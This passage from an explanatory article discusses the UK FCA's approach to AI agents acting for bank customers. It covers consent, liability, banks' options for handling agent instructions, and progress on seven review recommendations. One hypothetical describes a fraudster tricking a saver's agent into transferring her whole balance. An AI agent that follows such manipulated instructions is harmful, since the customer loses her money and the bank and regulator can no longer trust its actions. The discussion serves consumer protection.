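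The newer part was about customers who use an agent to deal with a firm. Albu reports that the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

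Suppose the saver with £20,000 in a 1% account uses an AI agent, and at 2am her bank receives an instruction to send all of it to a new account elsewhere that pays 4%. If the agent logged in with her password, the instruction looks as if it came from her. If the agent identified itself, the bank still has to find out whether she allowed it to move the full amount.

The answer could determine whether the saver or her bank loses £20,000. A bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. If the new account belongs to a fraudster who tricked the agent, the saver will say she never agreed to that payment, and the bank will say she gave the agent permission to act for her.

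The bank could refuse every instruction from an agent, which would be safe for the bank and would also benefit it by keeping her money in the 1% account. It could accept them all and hope the losses are small. Or it could send a message to her phone in the morning, showing the amount and the name of the receiving bank, and wait for her to approve the transfer. The third option would cost her about 55p of the extra interest if the transfer waits for eight hours, and it is plainly the best until there are common standards for agents.

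Such standards would save a lot of duplicated effort. If 20 banks each check agents in their own way, and ten companies make agents, there are 200 connections to build and test. With one standard, each of the 30 companies has to meet it once. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, but had set no date for it by 24 November.

*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that on 30 November the FCA outlined good and poor practice for AI agents and said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. A limit protects consumers only if they understand it. An agent that can move no more than £5,000 a day could still empty a £20,000 account in four days, which a saver who set that limit might not realise.

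### Where the recommendations stood in early December

Rusu said the FCA was embedding the recommendations, but this does not mean the Board had accepted them. An executive can continue a project that matches one of Mills's ideas without asking the Board to adopt it. EconoTimes had reported in October that the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into existing work, which is consistent with Alder's statement in July that the recommendations built on what the FCA was already doing.

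The table matches each recommendation to related work the FCA had announced by 5 December 2026. Some of that work began before the review, so a match doesn't show that the review caused it.

| Recommendation | Related work by 5 December 2026 | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review general-purpose AI tools | Expectations for companies that build agents | Whether the review had started |
| 2. Coordinate with other authorities | Joint statement and open letter from four regulators | A joint plan for AI incidents |
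| 3. Monitor autonomy and clarify rules | October paper and November expectations | How much testing is enough |
| 4. Expand the AI Lab | Support for firms that develop and test agents | Whether the Lab would study models itself |
| 5. Framework for AI agents | Planned policy sprint | Its date, and who would write the standards |
| 6. AI-enabled supervision | Plan to become an "agentic regulator" | How far people would check its actions |
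| 7. Free public AI service | None identified | Who would run it and pay for it |

The FCA had made the most progress on the recommendations it could carry out with its own staff and powers. The free public service needs money and partners, and would be most useful to people whom firms find unprofitable to serve.

In early December it was unclear whether the FCA had begun the perimeter review or whether the Board had formally accepted any of the seven recommendations. Mills's suggested window for the review opened on 6 October and was due to close on 6 January 2027. The Board publishes its minutes some time after each meeting, so a decision made in the autumn might not become public until the new year.

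The FCA may have narrowed the possible outcomes of the perimeter review in advance. Slaughter and May list three, including a recommendation that the government move the perimeter, but in October the FCA's Sara Woodroffe had ruled out calling for legislative change. Unless the evidence changes the FCA's mind, the remaining outcomes are new guidance or no change, and the FCA had already issued some guidance in November.

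That would disappoint those in the industry who wanted chatbots to face the same rules as advisers. It might still be reasonable if the review showed that few people come to harm. To find out, the FCA would have to collect evidence on what general-purpose AI tools tell savers and what those savers do next, which was not the aim of either the October paper or the November expectations. If the FCA has not finished that work by 6 January, it will not have broken a promise, because Mills had only asked it to consider the idea.
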